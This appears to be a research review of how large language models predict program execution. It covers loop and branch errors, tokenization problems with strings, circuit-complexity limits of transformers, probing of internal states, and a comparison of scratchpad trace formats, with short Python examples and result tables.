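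*Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* compares how well models predict branches and loops in 200 programs. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model tested, got all the branches right in 55% of programs, and all the loop variables and the sequences they run over in 40%. Branches are easier to guess because the answer is either yes or no. In the more complex half of the programs, which have more branches to get right, the scores are closer, at 30% for branches and 26% for loops.

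### Arithmetic slips

One of Abdollahi and colleagues' examples involves a sequence in which the odd entries depend on earlier ones. In simplified form, the code is:

```
t = [1, 3]
for i in range(2, 6):
    if i % 2 == 0:
        t.append(1 + i // 2)
    else:
        t.append(t[i-1] + t[i-2] + 1 + (i+1) // 2)
```

The correct result is [1, 3, 2, 8, 3, 15]. At i = 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash added 2 + 3 + 1 + 2 and got 9. That error changes the last entry to 16, but the 3 before it is still right because entries at even values of i depend only on i. An arithmetic error may therefore leave part of the state correct, because it affects only the values calculated from it.

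Predictions can also go wrong because a model miscounts. Given a list of 50 a's and 50 b's, the same model counted 48 of each. Hasanov and colleagues describe a trace of a CRUXEval function that is largely correct but fails because the model miscounts characters.

Abdollahi and colleagues tested whether supplying correct arithmetic would fix calculation errors. For 439 errors, they used Python to work out the correct result of the failed step, then gave it to the model along with the correct part of its reasoning. The model then got 258 of the answers right, or about 59%. In the other 181 cases, some models failed to use the correct value, and others made new mistakes later in the run. Giving models a calculator would probably help less than this did, because the researchers also showed the model where it had gone wrong.

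### Nested loops and changing lists

In a nested loop, the inner loop may run a different number of times on each pass of the outer one:

```
count = 0
for i in range(4):
    for j in range(i, 4):
        count += 1
```

The inner loop makes 4, 3, 2 and then 1 passes, so `count` is 10. A model that restarts `j` at 0 each time gets 16. To follow this code, a model has to track two positions and reset one of them at the right time.

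Roy and colleagues cite CodeMind, a 2024 benchmark, as finding that models get worse at predicting outputs as programs become more complex. *A Tool for In-depth Analysis of Code Execution Reasoning* (2025) found that models, especially small open ones, handled conditions better than loops and struggled when either was nested. *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* found that nested code was still the hardest kind for newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5-mini.

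Changing a list while looping over it causes a different problem:

```
nums = [1, 2, 3, 4]
for n in nums:
    if n < 3:
        nums.remove(n)
```

This loop appears to remove both 1 and 2, but the result is [2, 3, 4]. After Python removes the 1, the 2 moves into the first position, but the hidden iterator advances to the second position, which now holds the 3. Even a model that copies every visible variable correctly can miss this skip.

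CWM fails on loops like this in CRUXEval. It also fails in the opposite way on a program that loops over `numbers[index:]` and inserts each element into `numbers`. The slice is a copy, so the loop has a fixed length and ends normally. But CWM's trace kept going until it ran out of space, as if the loop ran over the growing list itself.

### Answering from a familiar pattern

Sometimes a model may not follow the loop at all:

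```
def fib(n):
    a, b, c = 1, 1, 1
    for _ in range(n):
        a, b, c = b, c, a + b
    return a
```

Although this function is called `fib`, it computes each new value by adding the values two and three places back, so `fib(10)` returns 12. A model that relies on the name could easily predict 55, the tenth Fibonacci number.

There's good evidence that models take this kind of shortcut. In *When Names Disappear* (2025), replacing the names in a program usually lowered accuracy, although it doesn't change what the program does. When the researchers changed the input but kept the original names, models sometimes gave the correct output for the old input. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick did this most on LiveCodeBench. When the names were replaced too, the old outputs nearly disappeared, which suggests that the names had helped the models recall them.

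Among the newer models that Spiess and colleagues tested, GPT-5.2 scored 99% on the original CRUXEval questions, but 80% with new inputs and 76% with new variable names. Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 98% or above with either change. Memorisation could explain GPT-5.2's drop, but so could the new names, which came from unrelated projects and may have been misleading. The models also ran on default settings, so they may have done different amounts of reasoning.

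### Where CWM fails on short programs

*Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) examines the errors of CWM, a model that writes out its trace. After each line, CWM records the values of all variables, with a short mark for those that haven't changed. Rahmani tested it on CRUXEval-O and on output questions made from HumanEval, the original version of HumanEval+.

| Benchmark | Questions | Right | Wrong | Trace cut off |
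|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRUXEval-O | 800 | 85.0% | 14.2% | 0.8% |
| HumanEval | 723 | 91.4% | 4.5% | 4.1% |

The cut-off traces exceeded the token budget, the maximum length of the model's answer. The paper gives the budget as 8,000 tokens, while Rahmani's companion post, also called *Debugging Code World Models*, gives 32,000. These failures are rare on CRUXEval-O but make up nearly half of all failures on HumanEval. A nested loop over all pairs of positions in a 30-character string, like the one above, makes 465 inner passes. The trace would need 18,600 tokens at two lines per pass and 20 tokens per line, so with an 8,000-token budget the model could get every step right and still be cut off before the answer.

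Most of the other failures involve strings. On CRUXEval-O, the correct output was a string for 73% of the wrong answers, while strings make up 46% of all outputs. On HumanEval, the shares were 44% and 17%, but there were only 32 wrong answers. These figures group failures by output type, which isn't always the cause of the error. For example, the list-changing failures include programs that return a string. In the companion post, Rahmani counts 17 CRUXEval-O failures in which CWM tracked a loop or counter incorrectly without running out of space.

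### Why strings are hard

Rahmani attributes many of the string errors to tokenization, which splits a model's input into tokens. The tokenizer merges characters that often occur together, and the same characters can end up in different tokens depending on the surrounding text.

Take the string `a-.-.b` and the separator `-.`. Python splits the string into `'a'`, `''` and `'b'`, with an empty string in the middle because the separator occurs twice in a row. On its own, `-.` is a single token. But the tokenizer splits the longer string like this:

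`a` | `-` | `.-` | `.` | `b`

The separator `-.` doesn't appear as its own token in the tokenized string, so to find it the model has to identify the characters in each token and combine parts of different tokens. CWM predicted `'a'`, `'-'` and `'b'`.

To test whether strings were the problem, Rahmani had CWM run several simple functions nested inside one another, as in f(g(h(x))). With five functions, CWM got all ten questions right for each of seven other types of data: booleans, bitwise operations, ordinary arithmetic, single characters, lists, sets and dictionaries.

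For strings, he started with 25 functions and kept the 15 that CWM could run correctly at least 90% of the time when tested individually. CWM's average accuracy on those 15 was 95.3%. If errors simply compounded, as in p^T, it should have been right 79% of the time on five functions combined, but it was right 25% of the time.

| Functions | Expected from p^T | CWM |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 75% |
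| 3 | 87% | 58% |
| 4 | 82% | 39% |
| 5 | 79% | 25% |

So the functions become harder when they're combined, possibly because each one produces a stranger string for the next. For instance, putting hyphens between the letters of `qgjucy` gives `q-g-j-u-c-y`, which splits into quite different tokens.

However, the comparison with other data types isn't entirely fair, because the string functions involve more work as well as awkward tokens. They may have to change the case of every second letter or shift each letter through the alphabet, while the other functions do things like double a number, add a 0 to a list or return a value unchanged. Giving both groups the same number of operations per function would separate the effect of the tokens from the effect of the extra work.

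Rahmani also rewrote the programs that CWM got wrong, breaking complicated expressions into separate lines and replacing some string methods with loops over single characters. This raised the CRUXEval-O score from 85.0% to 90.4%, but the score for five string functions rose only from 25% to 28%. Since he rewrote only the failures, the scores could hardly have gone down. The gain on CRUXEval-O still suggests that some errors came from intermediate values missing from the trace.

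### Losing the place in the program

For longer runs, Rahmani used a permutation-tracking test. The program sets five variables and then rearranges their values 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 times. The model has to get all five final values right. With x, y and z as the variable names, Rahmani's three-variable example looks like this:

```
x, y, z = 6, 6, 8
x, y, z = y, z, x
x, y, z = y, x, z
```

Python reads all the values on the right of an assignment before it changes any variable on the left. After the second line the values are (6, 8, 6), and after the third they are (8, 6, 6).

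CWM got the second line right. It then wrote `x, y, z = z, x, y` in place of the third, though that command isn't in the program. It computed that command's result correctly as (6, 6, 8), but the trace no longer matched the program. Rahmani found that long runs usually failed this way. At 64 commands or more, CWM's accuracy was 0%.

He then used teacher forcing, supplying the correct command at each step so that CWM only had to predict the new values. Its accuracy was now about 90% even after 128 commands. So in this test, CWM predicted the wrong command far more often than it miscalculated a value.

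The 90% is more impressive if Rahmani supplied only the commands, as the paper says. CWM would then have carried its own values through all 128 updates, which takes an accuracy of about 99.92% per step. But the companion post describes supplying the correct values after each command as well. In that case CWM would have started every step from a correct state, and the 90% would be little evidence that it can carry values over a long run. The errors in the commands are real either way, since they appear in the traces that CWM wrote without help.

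### What a test without loops can show about loops

The permutation program is a list of up to 128 similar-looking commands with no loops, so it's easy to copy the wrong one. A loop has only a few lines to copy, but the model has to work out which line comes next and when to stop.

In a loop, the values can also determine which line runs next, as in the Collatz function. In Rahmani's test, the commands come in the same order whatever the values are. Teacher forcing would also give the model more information in a loop, because supplying the Collatz function's halving line as the next step reveals that n is even.

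The test also leaves out arithmetic, since its commands only move existing values around. This may be why its main type of error is so different from the one in Abdollahi and colleagues' study, where many of the programs involved large numbers. The type of model could matter as well, since the models in that study reasoned in ordinary language and CWM wrote a formal trace.

Straight-line code is sometimes easier than this. In *Code Simulation as a Proxy for High-order Tasks in Large Language Models* (2025), models reliably followed programs of 10 to 50 lines of additions, subtractions and copies, though they did much worse with logical operations. Those programs were shorter than the ones CWM got wrong, and the models had to give the final value of only one variable.

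The teacher-forcing result is still relevant to loops if Rahmani supplied only the commands, because it would mean that a model can carry several values through more than a hundred updates when it knows which line comes next. A test of whether it can do the same in a loop could use a body that chooses between two rearrangements depending on the current value of `x`. The model would have very little to copy and would need its own values to pick the right line.

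## Can a transformer track a changing state in principle?

A transformer can track a changing state in principle if it writes the states down as it goes. If it answers at once, it has only a fixed number of layers. For some kinds of update, researchers believe, but haven't proved, that no fixed number of layers is enough for runs of every length. Even when a working method exists, training may not find it, and a method that training does find may fail on runs longer than those in the training data.

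### A fixed number of layers

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, and then a small network transforms each vector separately. Each layer processes all the tokens at the same time, so a longer prompt means more work per layer but no extra layers.

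Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, has 28 layers. If it has to give the output of the Collatz function immediately, those 28 layers have to do the whole computation, whether the loop runs 8 times (starting from n = 6) or 111 times (starting from n = 27). Each value of n depends on the one before, so the obvious method takes 111 steps in order when n starts at 27.

Besides splitting up a sum, a model can shortcut some loops by combining updates before applying them. Suppose a program shuffles five variables eight times. The model could work out the joint effects of shuffles 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 7 and 8, all at the same time. It could then combine those four results in pairs, and finally combine the last two. That takes three rounds instead of eight, and 128 shuffles take only seven. In general, T updates take about log₂ T rounds.

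This works for shuffles because any sequence of them is equivalent to one of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects. For the Collatz loop, the combined rule keeps growing as more passes are merged. One pass has two cases, n even and n odd. Two passes together have three: n/4 if n is a multiple of 4, 3n/2 + 1 if n is any other even number, and (3n + 1)/2 if n is odd. Ten passes together have 144 cases, so merging passes this way soon stops saving anything.

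### The circuit limit

Theorists study what a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute by comparing it with circuits of logic gates. A circuit's depth is the longest path from an input bit to the output. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve, provided the number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the input. The gates can take any number of inputs and include majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1.

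*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0. (Strictly, the class is logspace-uniform TC0, which means an algorithm with very little memory can generate the circuit for each input length.) The proof assumes log precision, meaning that each number inside the transformer has on the order of log n bits when the input has n tokens. That's enough to count positions, since 16 bits can distinguish 65,536 of them. Without this assumption, a single number could hold an unlimited amount of information.

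*A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) shows that constant-depth threshold circuits can compute each component of a transformer, including the attention step. Stacking a fixed number of these circuits gives another constant-depth circuit, so the same is true of the whole transformer. Merrill and Sabharwal attribute this limit on depth to the parallelism that lets transformers train at a huge scale, and they expect other architectures with the same advantage to have similar limits.

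### Why five objects, and which step is a conjecture

Tracking five variables through a series of shuffles is the standard example of a problem that probably lies outside TC0. The permutation test that CWM failed at 64 commands is a problem of this kind.

With three objects, the problem is inside TC0. Any rearrangement of three objects consists of a rotation and possibly a swap. The result of a long sequence depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even and on the number of rotations modulo 3, where a rotation counts as negative if an odd number of swaps came before it. Majority gates can do this counting in constant depth. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) note in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* that five is the smallest number of objects for which the permutations can't be broken down into counts like these.

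The argument that a fixed-depth transformer can't compose permutations of five objects at every length relies on two theorems and a conjecture. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers can solve only problems in TC0. Another class, NC1, contains the problems solvable by circuits whose gates have two inputs and whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. In 1986, Barrington proved that every problem in NC1 can be rewritten as a problem of composing permutations of five objects. So if a fixed-depth transformer could compose such permutations at every length, TC0 would contain all of NC1. Most complexity theorists think it doesn't, but this has not been proved.

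Whether TC0 and NC1 are different still seems to be an open question, even though AI has recently settled many questions in theoretical computer science. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of AI-produced results from October, includes a proof that randomness adds no power to computation in logarithmic memory, but none of its 40 theoretical computer science titles is about separating TC0 from NC1.

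The conjecture isn't needed if the numbers inside the transformer have a constant number of bits. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that these transformers can solve only problems in AC0, a smaller class without majority gates. Theorists have known since the 1980s that AC0 circuits can't determine whether the number of 1s in a long input is odd or even. Tracking `x` and `y` through a program that sometimes swaps them requires solving this problem, because an even number of swaps restores the original order. So a constant-precision transformer that answers without intermediate steps provably can't track even two variables over runs of every length.

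The theorems concern models that must handle every length, so they don't rule out a model that handles 100 shuffles, which need only seven rounds of merging. They also don't explain CWM's failures, because CWM writes out its trace.

### What writing the states down changes

After a model writes a token, it runs through all its layers again with that token as part of the input. If it writes (10, 2) as the state of the Collatz loop, the next run can start from 10 instead of recomputing it from 6. The number of layers that run in sequence is then the model's depth times the number of tokens it writes, so it can grow with the length of the loop.

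*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* shows that a constant-depth transformer that writes T steps can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. Constant precision is enough, though the model's vectors must get slightly longer as the input grows. Roughly, the model can write the result of one gate at each step and look up the earlier results that gate depends on. In the paper's experiments, writing out steps greatly improved accuracy on composing permutations and repeated squaring, especially for transformers with few layers.

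A few written steps aren't enough for a transformer to track a changing state. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) finds that transformers gain little power if the number of steps is proportional to the logarithm of the input length, but more if it is proportional to the length itself. For an input of 1,000 tokens, that means about 10 steps versus about 1,000.

A trace can take many tokens, as CWM's cut-off traces showed. At 20 tokens per executed line, a loop of a million passes with two lines each would take 40 million tokens. Attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a trace roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

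### What training finds

Even if an architecture can express a method for tracking state, training may never produce it, or may produce one that works only up to a certain length.

Li and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of 100 permutations, mostly starting from Pythia-160M, a small open language model. They generated a million sequences for three objects and a million for five, kept 90% for training, and gave the model the correct order of the objects after every permutation. The models learned both tasks, with near-perfect accuracy up to roughly the training length and a steep drop beyond it. So a transformer can express a solution for sequences of 100 permutations, and training can find one, but these models did not stay accurate on arbitrarily long sequences.

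A model can also rely on a shortcut for a long time during training. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer transformer on 17-line programs made of assignments such as `k = 2`, `j = k` and `w = j`, then asked for the value of one variable, which took up to four lookups to find. The model first learned only that the answer is a number, which gave an accuracy of about 12%. It then jumped to 56% by favouring numbers from the first two lines, where the answer often was. Accuracy rose to 99% only much later in training, when the model started following the assignments, and eventually passed 99.9%. These programs have no loops, but a model trained on loop traces could also look fairly competent by learning to guess in this way.

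### Learning from printed values

In February 2026, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, moved the permutation task closer to ordinary language-model training. Their training texts look like a session at a Python prompt. Commands shuffle the variables, and now and then a print statement reveals part of the state:

```
>>> a, b, c, d, e = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5
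>>> a, b, c, d, e = c, a, b, e, d
>>> a, b, c, d, e = b, e, a, d, c
>>> print(b)
4
```

The model gets information about the state only from the printed values. If the program printed all the variables each time, the model could ignore everything before the last print.

Siems and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a pretrained transformer, on sessions of 64 commands. When each command swapped only two variables, accuracy fell as prints went from one after every command to one after every four. When commands could rearrange all five variables, the model didn't learn the task at any print frequency. They conclude that transformers fail "even with dense reveals", but these results don't fully support that, since the model did far better on the swap task with frequent prints than with sparse ones.

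They then trained three models of about 280 million parameters from scratch. One was a transformer, and the other two were versions of DeltaNet, a linear recurrent neural network (RNN). A linear RNN has a memory H of fixed size and updates it at every token:

H_i = A(x_i) · H_(i−1) + B(x_i)

Here x_i is the current token's vector, and A and B are matrices computed from it. In DeltaNet, A = I − βkkᵀ, where k is a unit vector and β is a number. Multiplying the memory by A scales the part along k by 1 − β and leaves the rest unchanged.

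The range of β is crucial. Suppose the memory holds two values (x, y), and k = (1, −1)/√2. With β = 2, the update swaps the values, giving (y, x). With β = 1, it replaces both with their average, so the memory no longer records which value was where. The standard DeltaNet only allows β up to 1, and the extended version raises this limit to 2.

Training started with 8 commands and a print after each one, and progressed to 64 commands with a print after every eight. The final test used 128 commands with a print after every 16. Only the extended DeltaNet learned to track the state reliably, in all five training runs. One of its attention-like components, the third head in layer 12, consistently set β close to 2. Restricting β to 1 in that head badly damaged accuracy, but doing so in any other head made no difference.

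The limit on fixed-depth transformers doesn't explain why the transformer failed. It had 18 layers, and merging 64 shuffles in pairs takes only six rounds. Li and colleagues' transformers had learned sequences of 100 shuffles, but with far more examples and the full correct state after each shuffle. The transformer in this experiment had 15,000 sessions per training stage and received only part of the state at each print. I read the result as evidence that state tracking is hard for transformers to learn from sparse information. It is weaker evidence about what they can express. The programs also had no branches or loops, so the experiment didn't test tracking through them.

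### When the code hides a step

The text of these sessions shows exactly what happens at each step, but Siems and colleagues argue that real code often doesn't. A program may branch on a random number or on data from another computer. A model may skip a loop that takes a lot of compute and have to estimate its effect. In input prediction, several inputs may be right. In each case, the model has to track a probability distribution over the possible states.

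If a program with two variables runs `if random() < 0.5: a, b = b, a`, each order has probability 1/2 afterwards. If `print(a)` then shows the original value of `a`, this rules out the swapped order, and the original order has probability 1. In general, updating the probabilities after a print means setting those of the states it rules out to 0 and dividing the rest by their sum so that they add up to 1 again.

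A linear RNN can't do this division inside its memory, because dividing by a sum isn't a linear operation. Suppose half of the remaining probability moves to a certain state at each step, and a print then rules that state out. The correct distribution over the other states is the same after every print, but the undivided numbers in the memory halve each time. After 100 prints, they are about 10⁻³⁰ of their original size and can get lost in rounding. An RNN with nonlinear updates could rescale them at each step.

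This part of the paper is a mathematical argument about two natural ways to store the distribution, with no experiments on trained models. The argument also doesn't apply to every loop. Nothing in the Collatz run is hidden given the code and the input, and a model that writes out every state doesn't have to estimate the effect of skipped passes.

### Looking for program states inside a model

A model could track a state internally without writing it down. Researchers look for this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something, such as a variable's value, from the model's internal vectors.

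In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) trained a 350-million-parameter transformer on 500,000 short programs in Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid. Each program followed five examples of the grid before and after it ran, but the training text never showed the states in between. By the end of training, the model could write a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of examples.

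As the model wrote each program, probes were used to predict the robot's position, its direction and whether an obstacle was in front of it. A linear probe scored 63.2% and a two-layer network scored 82.3%. During the second half of training, the probes' scores and the model's ability to write correct programs rose closely together.

But the probe may be computing the states itself. The model's vectors might only record which commands it has written so far, and the probe, trained on the correct states, might learn to run those commands. A common control, from Hewitt and Liang, retrains the probe on random labels to see how much it can learn by itself. Jin and Rinard point out that this control wouldn't test this explanation, because running the commands wouldn't produce random labels.

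They changed the meaning of the commands instead. In one version, "turn left" and "turn right" swapped meanings. In another, all five commands got new meanings. For example, "turn right" moved the robot forward. They worked out the states that the same programs would produce under the new meanings and trained new probes to predict those states from the same vectors. If the vectors held only a list of commands, the new probes should do as well as the original ones.

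| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right exchanged | All commands changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

All the scores fell, which suggests that the vectors contain something about the real states. But the two-layer probe still reached 76.1% with meanings the model had never encountered, so the 82.3% would be misleading on its own. The evidence is the gap of 6 to 12 points between the first and last columns. The programs also had no loops or branches.

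### Changing the internal state

Another way around the objection is activation patching, which changes the model's internal vectors to see whether its answer changes. Wu and colleagues ran their model on a program, then replaced some of its vectors with those from a run on a copy with a different starting number. If the model then gave the answer for the copy, those vectors must have carried the number. This let them trace the number from one assignment to the next through particular attention heads.

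Li and colleagues used probes and patching, and found two methods in their models. Some models merged neighbouring permutations, so the number of permutations each vector covered doubled with each layer. Others first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then used merging to find the correct order among those left. Which method a model learned could depend on the order of the training data. The models that only merged tended to do better on longer sequences.

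Li and colleagues found no sign that any model went through the permutations one by one. They caution that their evidence is consistent with these two methods but doesn't prove that the models follow them exactly. If the models merge updates, their method suits shuffles, because shuffles always combine into another shuffle, but it wouldn't carry over easily to something like the Collatz loop.

### Values inside loops

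In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied the internals of models as they predicted the output of short loops. Each loop was paired with a program that wrote out the same updates one after another, and every answer was a single digit. The main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, had to answer without writing any intermediate steps.

They used a linear probe to find the layer at which the correct answer first became readable. They also copied the vector from each layer into a new prompt that had the question but not the code, then ran the remaining layers. Those layers couldn't see the code, so a correct answer had to come from the copied vector. Across loops and five other kinds of program, the model could first use the copied answer an average of 10.7 layers after the probe could first read it, a gap of more than a third of the model's depth.

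The answer became readable at about the same layer whether the program used a loop or had the loop written out, but the model more often reached the point where it could use the answer in the loop version. Chen, Guo and colleagues took 70 written-out programs that the model got wrong and copied in part of the computation from layers 25 and 26 of the matching loop. This corrected 13 of the answers, while copying from a random program corrected none.

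Models can also reach a correct answer and then output a wrong one. In straight arithmetic programs, a usable correct answer appeared but the final output was wrong in 25.4% of cases with two steps and 47.5% with four. All these programs were short, so the results don't show what happens in a loop that runs hundreds of times.

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) show in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* that a probe on real code can easily look better than it is. They ran solutions to standard Python problems and trained probes to read a variable's final value from four code models. For three of the models, the probe was right about three times as often as a random guess among ten possible values. But the correct value often appears in the prompt, so picking a value from the prompt at random would be right about 31% of the time. None of the probes clearly beat that.

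Probing gave a better result with Python programs whose final value doesn't appear in the prompt. When any of six models gave a wrong value, a probe could recover the right one far more often than chance. But the right value was the model's second choice in 29% to 41% of these cases, and the probe never did better than the model's own output scores.

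## How should a trace be written so that a model can follow a long loop?

In published tests, models follow long loops best when they keep rewriting a single state instead of adding each new state to a growing list. With this format, a model with 8 billion parameters followed a binary counter through 14,055 steps without a mistake. On short functions, keeping the earlier states in view helps a little, and Meta's CWM did best when it reasoned in ordinary language.

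### The original scratchpad

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, introduced the scratchpad, a stretch of text in which a model writes intermediate results before its final answer. For a program, the scratchpad alternates between the current state and the line that runs next. The first two passes of the Collatz loop for n = 6 look like this, with each pair on one row to save space:

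```
state: {"n": 6}               line: steps = 0
state: {"n": 6, "steps": 0}   line: while n != 1:
state: {"n": 6, "steps": 0}   line: if n % 2 == 0:
state: {"n": 6, "steps": 0}   line: n = n // 2
state: {"n": 3, "steps": 0}   line: steps = steps + 1
state: {"n": 3, "steps": 1}   line: while n != 1:
state: {"n": 3, "steps": 1}   line: if n % 2 == 0:
state: {"n": 3, "steps": 1}   line: n = 3 * n + 1
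state: {"n": 10, "steps": 1}  line: steps = steps + 1
state: {"n": 10, "steps": 2}  line: while n != 1:
```

Besides giving the model more computation, writing the states down makes it choose exact values. A network's internal vectors can drift a little with every update, but the model has to write a specific number, such as 3. Nye and colleagues expected this to stop small errors from building up. It doesn't correct a wrong number, which stays in the trace where later steps can use it.

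They fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on small synthetic programs made of `while` loops and conditions. It got 41.5% of the test programs right with a scratchpad and 20% when it had to answer directly. Programs written by people were harder. For these, they used MBPP, Austin and colleagues' collection of short Python problems, and counted a problem as solved only if all three of its outputs were right. After training on 374 problems, the scratchpad model solved 5.1% and the model that answered directly solved 10.3%.

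With more traces, the scratchpad model overtook the direct model. The researchers had the model write 17,000 new programs and traced them all, including the incorrect ones, since a trace of an incorrect program still shows accurately what that program does. The scratchpad model's score rose to 17.3%, while the direct model's fell to 5.1%. Adding traces of contest submissions and millions of single-line examples raised the scratchpad model's score to 26.6%. These scores cover only 212 of the 500 test problems, because the other traces didn't fit within the model's 512-token output limit.

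The benefit seems to come from writing the steps down while solving the problem. In another of their experiments, some models learned to add long numbers with a scratchpad and then learned to answer without one. They did no better than models that had only ever answered directly. The best trace-trained model also got worse at writing programs, solving 54% of MBPP with 80 attempts per problem, against 62% for the original model.

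### The same loop in other formats

The full scratchpad repeats every variable at every step, although most steps change one variable or none. A compact scratchpad lists only the changes:

```
state: {"n": 6}      line: steps = 0
state: {"steps": 0}  line: while n != 1:
state: {}            line: if n % 2 == 0:
state: {}            line: n = n // 2
state: {"n": 3}      line: steps = steps + 1
state: {"steps": 1}  line: while n != 1:
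state: {}            line: if n % 2 == 0:
state: {}            line: n = 3 * n + 1
state: {"n": 10}     line: steps = steps + 1
state: {"steps": 2}  line: while n != 1:
```

Recording only the variables that change at each step saves tokens, but a variable's current value may then be far back in the trace. If a program sets `limit` before a loop and uses it 200 passes later, the model has to find that first entry and check that no later entry changed the value.

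CWM's format is a compromise. It names every variable at each step but writes two dots for a value that hasn't changed. It also treats the trace as a series of states and actions, where the action is the line of code that turns one state into the next. Special markers separate the parts and show whether the step is a call, an ordinary line, a return or an exception. Without the markers, the same two passes are:

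```
{"n": "..", "steps": "0"}   while n != 1:
{"n": "..", "steps": ".."}  if n % 2 == 0:
{"n": "..", "steps": ".."}  n = n // 2
{"n": "3", "steps": ".."}   steps = steps + 1
{"n": "..", "steps": "1"}   while n != 1:
{"n": "..", "steps": ".."}  if n % 2 == 0:
{"n": "..", "steps": ".."}  n = 3 * n + 1
{"n": "10", "steps": ".."}  steps = steps + 1
{"n": "..", "steps": "2"}   while n != 1:
```

The action is a copy of the source line, so if the program contains two identical lines, the model has to infer from the earlier steps which one ran.

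Armengol-Estapé and colleagues introduced the dynamic scratchpad, which drops the history altogether. The prompt contains the code and one state, and the model writes the next state. That state then replaces the old one in a fresh prompt. Starting from the halving line, the model makes these separate predictions:

| State in the prompt | State the model writes |
|---|---|
| line 5, n = 6, steps = 0 | line 8, n = 3, steps = 0 |
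| line 8, n = 3, steps = 0 | line 3, n = 3, steps = 1 |
| line 3, n = 3, steps = 1 | line 4, n = 3, steps = 1 |
| line 4, n = 3, steps = 1 | line 7, n = 3, steps = 1 |
| line 7, n = 3, steps = 1 | line 8, n = 10, steps = 1 |
| line 8, n = 10, steps = 1 | line 3, n = 10, steps = 2 |

The prompt stays about the same length however long the loop runs, but the state has to contain everything that affects what happens next. For `for c in ('a','b','a')`, that includes the iteration count, because the prompts for the first and third passes would otherwise be identical. A model with a full scratchpad can instead count the earlier passes in its own trace.

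A trace can also go below the level of lines, to bytecode instructions, which keep temporary values on a stack. In Python 3.10, `n = n // 2` becomes four instructions:

| Instruction | Stack afterwards | n |
|---|---|---|
| Load n | 6 | 6 |
| Load the constant 2 | 6, 2 | 6 |
| Divide and round down | 3 | 6 |
| Store the result in n | empty | 3 |

Each prediction is now tiny, but there are many more of them. A pass that halves n takes four lines and about 19 instructions.

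Finally, a model can narrate the run: "6 is even, so n becomes 3 and steps becomes 1. 3 is odd, so n becomes 10 and steps becomes 2." Meta also trained CWM on narrated traces, partly in the hope that what it learned would carry over more easily to ordinary reasoning. Narration can explain why something happens and summarize repetitive steps, such as by saying that 16 takes four halvings to reach 1. But the values have no fixed place in the text, so they're harder for a program to check, and a skipped update is easy to miss.

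The table gives rough token counts for one pass of the Collatz loop, assuming 10 tokens for a line of code, 14 for a state with both variables, and 30 for a bytecode state with its stack.

| Format | Tokens per pass | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Full scratchpad | 95 | Results computed partway through a line |
| Compact scratchpad | 65 | The same, plus values that haven't changed |
| CWM's format | 100 | The same as the compact scratchpad |
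| Dynamic, by line | 95, with one state kept | All earlier states, and results partway through a line |
| Dynamic, by bytecode | 570, with one state kept | All earlier states |
| Terse narration | 25 | Whatever the model decides to skip |

CWM's format is no shorter than the full scratchpad here because the values are so short, but the two dots would save a lot of space with a list of 50 elements.

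### Results on short functions and nested loops

Armengol-Estapé and colleagues compared the formats by fine-tuning the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each of them. They tested output prediction on CRUXEval-O and on MBPP functions with nested loops. (The skipping versions can jump up to ten steps ahead.)

| Format | CRUXEval-O | Average steps | MBPP, nested loops | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
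| Direct answer | 49.3% | 1 | 47.3% | 1 |
| Full scratchpad | 78.7% | 10.8 | 64.5% | 58.2 |
| Compact scratchpad | 79.7% | 11.8 | 77.4% | 73.9 |
| Dynamic, one line | 73.3% | 8.3 | 73.1% | 73.8 |
| Dynamic, one instruction | 73.5% | 38.8 | 78.5% | 351.3 |
| Dynamic, skipping lines | 60.8% | 2.9 | 43.0% | 15.4 |
| Dynamic, skipping instructions | 62.5% | 22.4 | 65.6% | 139.8 |

Without fine-tuning, the model scored 37.8% on CRUXEval-O. Training it to answer directly added 11.5 points, and writing out a full trace added almost 30 more. The one-point difference between the full and compact scratchpads is too small to be meaningful on 800 functions, but the dynamic scratchpad clearly scored lower than both.

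Most of that gap comes from indexing strings. Suppose a loop goes through the letters of "banana" and has just finished its third pass. A model with a scratchpad has a record of the letters already used, b, a and n, and can continue from there. A dynamic model has only the iteration count, so it has to find the fourth letter by counting from the start of the string, which the tokenizer may have split in an awkward place.

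Bytecode traces help when a line combines several operations. They made almost no difference on CRUXEval-O, where many errors involve a single indexing operation or built-in string method that bytecode can't divide. On the nested loops, they did 5.4 points better than the line version. However, the MBPP percentages are out of 93 functions, so that gap is only five functions. The full scratchpad scored 13 points below the compact one, a difference of 12 functions, which is harder to attribute to chance.

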